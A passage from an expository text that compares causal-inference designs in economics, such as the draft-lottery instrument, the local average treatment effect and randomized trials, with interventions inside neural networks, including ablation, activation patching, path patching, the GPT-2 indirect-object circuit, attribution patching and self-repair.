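Because the lottery numbers were random, the two groups differed at the start only by chance, and they had earned almost the same in 1969, before the army had drafted any men born in 1950. The exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the lottery number affected earnings only through military service, is harder to defend. Some eligible men stayed in college to defer the draft, and the extra education may have raised their pay. If it added $100 to the eligible group's average, then service must have lowered that average by $536, and its true effect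 would be −536/0.159, or about −$3,370. Ignoring the $100 would therefore put the estimate off by more than $600, because the calculation divides by 0.159.

The problem grows as the instrument becomes weaker, that is, as it shifts the treatment less. If eligibility had raised the probability of serving by only one percentage point, a random difference of $30 between the groups would have moved the estimate by $3,000. Using many weak instruments together also biases the estimate toward that of the ordinary regression it was supposed to improve on, because in any given sample some of the instruments will happen to be correlated with the confounders.

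In 1991, Angrist and Alan Krueger used quarter of birth as an instrument to study how schooling affects pay. Pupils born early in the year reach the legal leaving age after slightly less schooling. John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker showed in 1995 that the study's larger sets of instruments were too weak. Even when they replaced the real quarters of birth with random ones, the method produced plausible estimates with small standard errors. Economists now routinely report how strongly an instrument shifts the treatment.

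### Randomized trials: small classes and cash for mothers

In a randomized trial the researcher holds the lottery, and the estimate is a simple difference in averages:

τ = average outcome of the treatment group − average outcome of the control group

The standard error of the difference in mean outcomes between the two groups is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome in each group and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people. To check that the random assignment worked, researchers compare the groups before treatment, when any differences should be small enough to be due to chance.

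The Tennessee STAR experiment randomly assigned more than 10,000 pupils to classes of different sizes from kindergarten through third grade. The small classes had about 15 pupils and the others about 25. Some pupils dropped out of the data, and others moved into smaller classes after the random assignment. If determined parents arranged those moves, comparing pupils by the class they actually attended would bring back the original confounder. The usual solution is to compare pupils by the class they were first assigned to, then divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in actual class size, which makes the assignment an instrumental variable. Krueger's 1999 analysis allowed for both problems and still found clear gains in small classes.

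Mexico's Progresa program offered mothers cash if they went to prenatal appointments, had their children's nutrition monitored and kept them in school. Its designers chose by lottery who would receive the offer first. Angrist and Pischke quote Paul Gertler, one of the original investigators, who credits Progresa with the spread of similar programs to thirty countries. A trial in India tested small loans to business owners in slums by randomizing more than 100 neighborhoods. Assigning neighborhoods rather than individuals helps when one person's treatment may affect others, as when a borrower's new shop takes customers from a neighbor's. It also makes the estimates less precise, because people in the same neighborhood resemble one another and so provide less independent evidence.

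A trial can still go badly wrong. When American researchers tested guaranteed minimum incomes in Seattle, Denver and Gary, Indiana, in the 1970s, many families left the studies and others misreported their incomes. Angrist and Pischke accept that a good observational study can be more convincing than a trial with such problems. Some trials are hardly conceivable, such as randomly sending immigrants to a city to measure the effect on wages. But in 1980 a boatlift from Cuba enlarged Miami's labor force by about 7 percent in three months, and David Card studied the result as a natural experiment.

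### The local average treatment effect

Military service presumably harms some men's earnings more than others'. In 1994 Guido Imbens and Angrist showed that when effects differ, an instrument measures the average effect among compliers. In the draft lottery, compliers are men who would serve if their number made them eligible and would not serve otherwise. Always-takers would serve whatever their number, and never-takers would not serve at all. The argument also requires monotonicity, which rules out men who would serve only if they were not eligible.

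Eligibility makes no difference to whether always-takers and never-takers serve, so under the exclusion restriction it makes no difference to their earnings. Any effect of eligibility on average earnings must come from the compliers:

effect of eligibility on earnings = share of compliers × average effect of service on compliers

Dividing both sides by the share of compliers, 0.159, gives the ratio from the draft study. Its estimand is the local average treatment effect, or LATE:

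LATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) > D(0)]

Here E means an average, Y(1) and Y(0) are a man's earnings with and without service, and D(1) and D(0) indicate whether he would serve if eligible and if not. The condition after the vertical bar restricts the average to compliers. Researchers can estimate the number of compliers and their average characteristics, but can't identify them individually. A veteran with a low number may have served only because he was drafted, or he might have volunteered anyway.

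The LATE can be far from the average effect on everyone. Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet (2025), in *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables*, write the gap as

LATE − average effect = share of non-compliers × (effect on compliers − effect on non-compliers)

In the draft example, 84.1 percent of the men are non-compliers. If service would not have changed their earnings, the average effect on all the men is −$436 rather than −$2,740. If service would have raised their earnings by $1,000, the average effect is a gain of about $405. The lottery data cannot be used to determine which of these is true.

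A study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes, shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Locher and colleagues estimated from its data that enrolling made compliers 19 percentage points more likely to see a primary care doctor. For all participants, the data were consistent with an average effect anywhere from −29 to +42 points. The lower part of that range is implausible, since few people would believe that free insurance keeps large numbers of patients away from doctors, but that judgment comes from outside knowledge rather than from the instrument.

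Economists and other researchers often overlook the distinction. Locher and colleagues reviewed 309 studies that used instrumental variables, published in leading journals of economics, political science, epidemiology and medicine. Many of the studies estimated a LATE, though few of the researchers expressed particular interest in compliers. Of the studies that estimated a LATE, 61 percent made claims suggesting an average effect for everyone. The reviewers applied a strict standard. One of their examples is a paper whose abstract reports that American counties with more historical immigration are richer today, without adding that this applies to counties where immigration depended on the railways. Omitting the qualification matters most when a government plans to extend a treatment to everyone. It matters less when the government is deciding whether to keep a draft lottery, because the compliers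 are the people it needs to know about.

### The dispute between design and theory

Structural models describe how people and firms make decisions, and economists use data to estimate the quantities that govern those decisions. Many economists who build these models thought the new designs had given up too much. James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa argued that researchers should start with an economic question and choose a method to answer it. Using an instrument often reverses that order, because the instrument determines which people the answer will be about. In his reply, "Better LATE than Nothing", Imbens accepted that the LATE is often not the quantity a researcher would have chosen. He defended it as what researchers could credibly learn from the data, and recommended reporting it separately from more speculative conclusions about the whole population. He later wrote that he and Angrist had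 begun by asking "what we could identify under reasonable assumptions."

Imbens's argument is logically stronger, because wanting to know the average effect does not make it possible to estimate. But the review by Locher and colleagues suggests that Heckman was right to worry about what researchers would do in practice. Those who accept an answer to a narrower question often present it as the answer to their original one.

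Another complaint is that a design can establish an effect without explaining it. Angus Deaton, quoted in Bergh and Wichardt's *On Credibility and Causality in Economics* (2024), wanted evaluations of development projects to look for "potentially generalizable mechanisms" that show why a project works and where it could work again. Angrist and Pischke reply that doctors have often known that a treatment works long before they knew how. They also argue that experiments can be designed to test theories. In one experiment, a lender offered people loans at randomly chosen interest rates, then lowered the rate for some of those who accepted. Among borrowers who paid the same rate, any difference in repayment between those who had accepted high and low offers reflects the kind of person each offer attracts. Among borrowers who accepted the same offer, any difference in repayment between those who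 paid high and low rates reflects how the rate itself changes behavior. Economic theory had distinguished these two mechanisms, but they are mixed together in ordinary loan records.

Michael Keane objected in 2010 that natural experiments also depend on economic theory, even if the researchers who use them seldom spell it out. Heckman had earlier given an example from the draft lottery. Employers who knew a young man's number might have been reluctant to train him if he was likely to be called up, which would have lowered his pay even if he never served. This would violate the exclusion restriction, and an economist would have to think about how employers behave to notice it, because the lottery's randomness would not reveal it. Angrist and Pischke largely agree, since they ask researchers to defend this kind of assumption. But Keane's objection weakens any suggestion that a good design allows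 researchers to interpret the data without theory.

Structural models are hardest to replace when a government is considering something that nobody has tried. Take the coffee market from the discussion of supply and demand, where demand was Q = 100 − 2P and supply was Q = 40 + P. A frost can reveal the slope of demand, but a frost is not a tax. To predict the effect of a new tax of 5 per unit, an economist needs both equations, with sellers now receiving P − 5:

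100 − 2P = 40 + (P − 5)

The price to buyers rises from 20 to about 21.7 and the quantity falls from 60 to about 56.7, so buyers bear a third of the tax. The model can also put a value on what buyers and sellers lose. These predictions depend on the accuracy of the two equations and the assumption that a tax would leave them unchanged. A natural experiment can complement a structural model by providing an estimate of one of its slopes.

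Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston made a similar case in 2010 about mergers, which regulators have to judge in advance. Earlier mergers may have involved different products and competitors, and regulators allowed them because they expected little harm, so their effects may be a poor guide to the next one. In the usual structural approach, an economist estimates how customers switch between products as prices change, assumes a form of competition between firms, and then simulates prices with and without the merger. Angrist and Pischke accept that regulators need forecasts but want evidence that the simulations produce good ones. In the comparisons they cite, simulations predicted air fares poorly after airline mergers, and simulated effects on the prices of breakfast cereal, motor oil and syrup did not match estimates made after the fact. For a new brand of toilet paper, one of three structural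 models came reasonably close.

That record is a good reason to distrust an untested simulation, but it doesn't show that regulators could do without simulations. The benchmarks were mostly difference-in-differences estimates, which could also be wrong. Angrist and Pischke's favored merger study found that prices rose at gasoline stations in California, but other economists failed to reproduce the result with different data. Design-based estimates are most useful to regulators as a test that structural models should have to pass, much as LaLonde used a trial to test nonexperimental methods.

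A study can find an effect in one place or at one scale without showing that it holds elsewhere. Angrist and Pischke reply that evidence is always local, and that adding a general theory does not make the underlying data more representative. They rely instead on an accumulation of studies. Bergh and Wichardt agree that no single study is enough, but worry that economists' high standards for individual studies have led the field to neglect other kinds of knowledge. They note that Imbens himself has cited smoking and lung cancer as a case in which people came to accept a causal claim without an experiment.

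### How far the designs have spread

Angrist and Pischke searched the full text of papers in EconLit, a database of economics research, for "empirical strategy", "identification strategy", "research design" or "control group". They got 19 hits for 1970–1989 and 742 for 1990–2009. They did not adjust these counts for growth in the number of papers, and they admit that using the term "research design" does not guarantee that a paper has a good one.

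Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Causal Claims in Economics*, measured the methods behind individual claims instead. They used a language model to extract claims from 44,852 working papers that two major research networks released between 1980 and 2023. They counted a claim as causal only if one of the four designs or a close relative supported it. On average, such claims made up 7.7 percent of a paper's claims in 1990, 8.6 percent in 2000, 21.5 percent in 2010 and 31.7 percent in 2020. Most of the growth came after 2000, well after the studies of the draft and the minimum wage that later work took as models. The growth also varied greatly across fields.

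| Field | Causal share of claims before 2000 (%) | Causal share of claims after 2000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 9.7 | 41.9 |
| Urban | 9.0 | 37.4 |
| Development | 6.9 | 37.2 |
| Behavioral | 6.5 | 33.4 |
| Finance | 6.6 | 22.1 |
| Macroeconomics | 6.3 | 12.9 |

Randomized trials grew fastest, from 0.8 percent of papers in 2000 to 8.0 percent in 2023. Difference-in-differences remained the most common of the four designs, rising from 10.5 percent in 1980 to 20.3 percent in 2023. The 1980 figure looks too high, since economists rarely used the term then, so the language model may have applied the label too broadly to older papers. Garg and Fetzer measure how often economists use these designs. They do not judge whether the claims are true, and they count a paper with a poor instrument the same as one with a good instrument.

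The Nobel committee for economics has recognized work on both randomized trials and natural experiments. In 2019 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer won the prize for their experimental approach to reducing global poverty. Half of the 2021 prize went to Card for his empirical work on labor markets, and Angrist and Imbens shared the other half for their methods of analyzing causal relationships.

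## Ablation and activation patching: experiments inside a trained model

Every research design in economics depends on something that changes the cause, such as a lottery, a cutoff, a state law or random assignment by a researcher. Inside a trained network, the researcher can set the cause directly. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, connect this to a standard philosophical account of causation, in which X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stayed fixed. Researchers can hold everything else fixed in a network with a few lines of code, which economists can almost never do in their own studies.

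A common alternative is to train a second program, called a probe, to read some piece of information from the activations. A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond, where a sophisticated enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond doesn't use it.

### Removing a component

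The simplest intervention is ablation. In the 1980s, researchers disabled parts of small networks at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in a damaged brain. Today they usually ablate a particular component, such as one attention head, and measure

effect of ablation = performance of the intact model − performance with the component's output replaced

The replacement value matters a lot. Suppose, for simplicity, that a head's output is a single number. It is 4 on the prompt under study, 2 on a matched prompt that calls for a different answer, and 3 on average over many such prompts.

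| Type of ablation | Replacement value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The average over a set of prompts | 3 |
| Resample | The value from a randomly chosen prompt | Varies around 3 |
| Counterfactual | The value from a matched prompt that lacks the relevant information | 2 |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the model's predictions least | Found by numerical search |

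Later components may work properly only when this head's output is somewhere near 3. Setting it to 0 then removes information about the prompt and also puts the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. They proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the output with a constant chosen to minimize spoofing. For the median component in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Neither zero nor the optimal constant carries information about the prompt, so the extra damage from zero ablation must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation is therefore a good way to measure how well a model could perform without a component, but it is less suitable for finding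 out what would happen if the component had carried different information.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on a common scale. If a is the component's value on the original prompt, m is the midpoint between that and its value on the matched prompt, and v is the replacement, the dose is

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

In the example, leaving the head alone is a dose of 1, mean ablation is a dose of 0, and copying the value from the matched prompt is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of (0 − 3)/(4 − 3) = −3. A researcher who used it to remove the head's signal would instead inject the opposite signal at three times the strength. As in Holland's point about class sizes, an effect is always relative to some alternative, and "without the head" leaves that alternative unspecified.

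### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces a model's activations with values from a real run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation as other names for the method. A standard example uses two prompts about landmarks and has four steps.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
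2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run.
4. For the readout, the researcher checks how far the output has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".

The readout is usually a difference in logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them to probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome", the model considers "Paris" about 55 times as likely, because e⁴ ≈ 55. Write LD for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the normalized effect

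effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. The effect is (0.5 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.5, so patching this one activation restores half of the difference in LD between the clean and corrupted runs. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change LD, and 1 means it restored LD to its clean value. The researcher then repeats the third step for every head, layer or position of interest.

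Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities partly because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer. If the probability of "Paris" is already close to zero in the corrupted run, a patch can hardly lower it further. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one to see which ones disrupt the answer.

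Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied this analysis to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias. Suppose that small classes raise scores partly because each pupil gets more of the teacher's attention. To measure that part, an economist would want to know how a pupil would score in a large class with the amount of attention the same pupil would have got in a small one. Even a randomized trial can't supply this score, because the pupil never attends both classes. As *PatchLens* (2026) explains, activation patching computes the corresponding quantity in a network, which is the output on the Colosseum prompt when one activation has the value it would have had on the Eiffel Tower prompt.

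In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls facts. They corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restored clean activations one place at a time. Restoring the early-middle layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL largely disappeared. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, but their evidence is tentative.

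### Path patching, one connection at a time

Changing a head's output affects every later component that uses it, while path patching isolates a single route. Suppose that in a toy network head A outputs 2, a later head B outputs three times A's output, and the final score is the sum of the two, 2 + 6 = 8. If A outputs 0 on another prompt, ordinary patching of A with that value lowers the score from 8 to 0, but it doesn't show how much of the drop came through B.

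To test only the connection from A to B, the researcher runs the model four times. The first run, on the other prompt, gives A's new value, 0. The second, on the original prompt, gives the normal values of all the heads. In the third, the researcher sets A to 0, freezes the other heads at their normal outputs, and records what B would compute, which is also 0. If there were another head between A and B, freezing it would stop the change from reaching B by that route. In the fourth, the researcher returns A to 2 and sets B to 0, and the model recomputes everything after B. The score is 2 + 0 = 2, so the route through B accounts for a fall of 6, and the direct route from A to the score accounts for the other 2. These parts sum to the total effect of 8 only because the toy network just adds and multiplies by constants, and they may not do so in a real network.

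### The circuit for indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. To their knowledge, this was the most detailed attempt yet to explain a complete behavior of a language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The task is convenient because the answer is a single token and a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

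The researchers started at the output and worked backward, using path patching to find the heads that affected each part they had already identified. They found 26 of the model's 144 heads this way and grouped them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect, at the second "John", that the name has already appeared |
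| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do much of the name movers' work after an ablation |

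A head gives each earlier position a weight, called attention, that determines how much information it takes from that position. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.59 out of 1. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one particular name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95 percent of cases, compared with under 20 percent for an average head.

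Another experiment resembled a trial that varies two treatments at once. Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. They wrote prompts that altered one kind of information, the other, or both, and patched in these heads' outputs. With P = 1 for the original position and −1 for an inverted one, and T = 1, 0 or −1 for the original, a random or the opposite name, the results were close to

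logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

With both signals inverted, the measured difference was −3.16, and the model favored "John" nearly as strongly as it had favored "Mary". So position mattered more than the name, which the model's answers on ordinary prompts could not have shown.

Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads, the backup name movers, began to contribute much more. The researchers guessed that dropout caused this. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network, so the network learns to work with parts missing.

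### How they tested the explanation

If 26 heads explain the behavior, the model should be able to do without the rest. To test this, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, except for a few kinds of component that they never ablated. They used mean ablation, with averages taken from prompts containing three different names. These averages retain the information that a name comes next, but not which name is repeated. The circuit alone achieved a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87 percent of the full model's 3.56. Researchers call how closely a circuit matches the full model's performance its faithfulness.

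Faithfulness turned out to be a weak test. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model. If a model computes the same answer by two parallel routes, a circuit containing just one of them can also score perfectly. The researchers therefore tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when both lose the same heads:

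incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference and K is any set of heads in the circuit. The score was low when K was random or consisted of a whole class of heads. But when a search algorithm chose K to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. The researchers acknowledged that their explanation was therefore missing something important. The circuit did better on a test of minimality. For each head, they found a set K such that removing the head in addition to K changed F by at least 1 percent of the original logit difference.

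### What later work changed

Discarding the repeated name should fail if both names appear twice, for instance if "Mary was happy" appears before John gives the drink. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the original circuit on such prompts.

| Times "Mary" appears | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
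|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original study, only the second "John" had an important route to the heads that detect repetition, so the faithfulness test cut off all the other words. On the new prompts, this left the second "John" as the only repeated name those heads could detect, which in effect gave the circuit the answer. The full model also detects the repeated "Mary", which makes its prediction less certain. The original prompts could not reveal this problem because they repeat only one name. The choice of heads was more reliable than the ablation procedure, since the new circuits the researchers found for these prompts included all the original heads.

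The backup heads also have a simpler explanation. Ahmad and colleagues found that a component's contribution often changes linearly with the dose applied to an earlier component. Suppose a head contributes 1 − 0.8λ to the right answer. In the intact model, where λ is 1, it adds only 0.2. When an ablation brings λ to 0, it adds 1 and appears to compensate for the damage, although the same formula describes its contribution in both cases. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on this task followed such a line, all with a negative slope. This fits the earlier observation that some backup heads helped slightly before the ablation. The other three heads remain unexplained, and the researchers claim a linear relationship only for doses between −1 and 1, so it may not describe the response to a zero ablation.

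Researchers still test new methods on this task, and in larger models too. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses it to compare six models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

### Advantages over an economist's experiment

In the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed six reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and read the strength of every connection. Many image networks reuse the same weights across the image, so there are far fewer distinct neurons to understand. Researchers can also search for the input that activates a neuron most, ablate or edit any part of the network, and study exactly the same network as their colleagues.

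Most of these advantages hold against economics too, and some are larger. Because an experiment on a network yields both potential outcomes for every prompt, it needs no comparison group, and its results are much more precise. Suppose that logit differences vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 3, while the effect of a patch varies with a standard deviation of only 0.5. A researcher who had to split 100 prompts into two groups, as in a trial on people, would get a standard error of

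√(3²/50 + 3²/50) = 0.6

When the researcher observes both outcomes for all 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The split trial would need 144 times as many prompts to reach the same standard error. The researcher also sees the effect on each prompt, so they can tell a patch that does nothing from one that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half.

These experiments also have no dropouts or refusals. When a researcher overwrites an activation, it takes the new value every time. The draft lottery didn't fully determine who served, so economists could estimate the effect of service only for compliers. The readout also has no reporting errors like those in the telephone survey of fast-food restaurants. Anyone with the weights and the prompts can repeat the test, so a skeptic doesn't need to ask for confidential payroll records. Olah gives the example of neuron 4c:447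 in a well-known image network. Researchers at different institutions can all check that it is a car detector.

Olah also noted that, even with these advantages, researchers often don't know all the things a neuron might be detecting. One that responds to dogs' heads, for example, might be detecting ears, eyes or fur. Economists, by contrast, usually start with a named cause, such as the minimum wage, but struggle to vary it.

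### How many runs it takes to test everything

Each patch takes one forward pass, in which the network computes its output from its input, so internal interventions are often described as needing very little computation. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on one pair of prompts takes 144 patched runs plus one clean and one corrupted run. Repeating this for 500 pairs takes 73,000 runs of a small model. By comparison, the Tennessee class-size experiment followed its pupils for four school years.

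The number of patched runs grows with the number of components. Many researchers now prefer to study features, which they get by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one component at a time can miss interactions, so researchers may also want to test components in pairs. The table gives the number of patched runs for one pair of prompts, and its row for features assumes 25,000 per layer. Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights.

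| Components | Runs to test each one | Runs to test every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in GPT-2 Small | 144 | 10,296 |
| Features in GPT-2 Small | 300,000 | 45 billion |
| Attention heads in Chinchilla | 5,120 | 13.1 million |
| Neurons in Chinchilla at each of 1,024 positions | 2.7 billion | 3.6 billion billion |

The figure of 2.7 billion neurons comes from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). If each run took a tenth of a second, testing every neuron in turn would take more than eight years, and testing every pair would take about 12 billion years. Only a small fraction of features are active on any prompt, so ablating each active one takes fewer runs than the table suggests. Testing every larger combination is impractical even in small models. The 26 heads in the circuit that identifies indirect objects have about 67 million subsets, so the completeness test used only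 some of them.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the components from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass is the calculation that training uses to find how the output would respond to a tiny change in each number inside the network. The method assumes that this slope stays the same over the whole distance from the old activation a to the new one a′:

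estimated effect = (a′ − a) × slope of the output at a

Suppose the output is 0.1a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 5. The true effect is 0.1 × 25 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.4. The slope at a = 1 is 0.2, so the linear estimate is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. This is only a third of the true effect because the slope increases with a.

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the method misses important components. The first is when a head's attention is close to its limit, so a tiny change has almost no effect although a large one could redirect the attention entirely. The second is when a component has opposite effects by different routes. If it adds 10 directly and subtracts 9 through later components, its total effect is 1. An estimate of −9.9 for the indirect part is wrong by only 10 percent, but it reduces the estimated total to 0.1. Their improved method recalculates the attention exactly and, to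 deal with cancellation, blocks the indirect routes through one layer at a time.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors in models with up to 9 billion weights. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. On the task with Mary and John, attribution patching underestimated the effect of GPT-2's head 4.11, one of the circuit's previous token heads, by a factor of 4.4. It ranked the head 27th instead of 7th, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 would have missed it.

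Their correction adds a term for the curvature of the output. In the example, the slope rises by 0.2 for each unit of a, so the extra term is ½ × 4² × 0.2 = 1.6, which equals the whole shortfall. In a real network the curvature also changes along the way, so they offer a version that divides the distance into several steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching, error (%) | One-step correction (%) | Five-step correction (%) |
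|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recall of facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well in the first two rows, but a single step more than doubles the error in the third, and nothing helps much with the recall of facts. For the models with 8 or 9 billion weights, the one-step version took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours per task on one graphics processor, which costs much less than a field experiment.

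In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use a small sample of exact measurements to correct quick estimates, an approach economists would recognize. They patch a sample of components exactly, find the median error of the quick estimates in that sample, and adjust all the other estimates by that amount. They use the remaining computing time for exact patches of the components that look most important. With 256 exact patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time only on the components that looked most important. It took one to about two seconds per layer. The method also helped in a model with 32 billion weights, where the 256 patches covered only 1 percent of the neurons in each layer.

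When Zhang and colleagues calculated the adjustment from the components that looked most important instead of a representative sample, it made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. This is an ordinary sampling mistake, like judging a job program's effect on everyone from its effect on the most eager applicants, and it can happen even when interventions are easy to run. But Zhang and colleagues could discover the mistake by patching every component and comparing the results with their estimates, whereas LaLonde had only one trial to compare his estimates with and most economists have none.

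### Access, prompts and labels

Patching also requires the model's weights, which companies that sell access to their best models usually keep secret. Millière and Buckner point out that outsiders don't even know the size of GPT-4. Only a company's own staff can run these experiments on such models, so outsiders can't check the results.

Someone also has to write the contrasting prompts. The prompts in each pair should differ only in the detail of interest and should usually have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates with single-token names, places and objects. Li and Janson warn that devising such pairs takes human ingenuity for each new task and may be impossible for more general behaviors. Swapping "Mary" for another name is easy, but it is much harder to find a minimal change to a prompt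 that would change only, for example, the model's willingness to flatter the user.

Finally, researchers need to score the outputs. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives easy scoring as one reason for still using the task with Mary and John, since the right answer is a single token. If the behavior is giving dangerous advice or misleading a user, the model has to write whole paragraphs, and a person or another model has to judge them. Testing 144 heads on 500 prompts would produce 72,000 texts to grade. Graders make mistakes and disagree with one another, so their scores contain measurement error that the experiment had avoided inside the network.

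## What an internal intervention shows and what it misses

When a researcher ablates an attention head and the output changes, the experiment has measured the effect of that ablation on that prompt. The researcher usually wants to know something different, which is what the head does when nobody interferes with it. Economists face a similar problem. The Vietnam draft lottery measured the effect of military service on men who served because of their draft numbers, but a government might want to know its effect on all men. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the estimand a study identifies from the one its readers want.

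Even perfect control over an intervention does not guarantee that its effect shows how the network normally works. Other parts of the network may respond to the change, and the effect may depend on what those parts are doing. The change may also put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, or alter the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

### Redundancy and compensation

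Suppose two heads, A and B, can each supply the right answer, and a later component passes on the larger of their outputs. Both heads output 4, so the score is 4. Removing either head leaves the score at 4, but removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

A backup head can produce the same results in a different way. Suppose now that the score is the sum of A's and B's outputs, and that B makes up the difference whenever A's output is below 4.

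| Heads removed | Redundant heads: A, B | Score | Backup head: A, B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4 | 4 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| A | 0, 4 | 4 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| B | 4, 0 | 4 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The scores match in every row, so ablation can't show which arrangement the network has. The researcher can find out by recording what each head outputs in the intact model.

In a transformer this is fairly easy. The components add their outputs to a running total, from which the last step computes the logits, so a researcher can work out how much a component's own output adds to the logit of the right token. This amount is the component's direct effect. If an ablation lowers the logit by less than the direct effect it removed, something later in the network has made up the difference:

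self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

For example, if ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole layers of attention heads. After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed much more to the answer. Other late components, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout caused the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small. Google DeepMind trained its model without dropout, so dropout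 can't be the general cause of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families also self-repair on ordinary text when a single attention head is removed. The repair was incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

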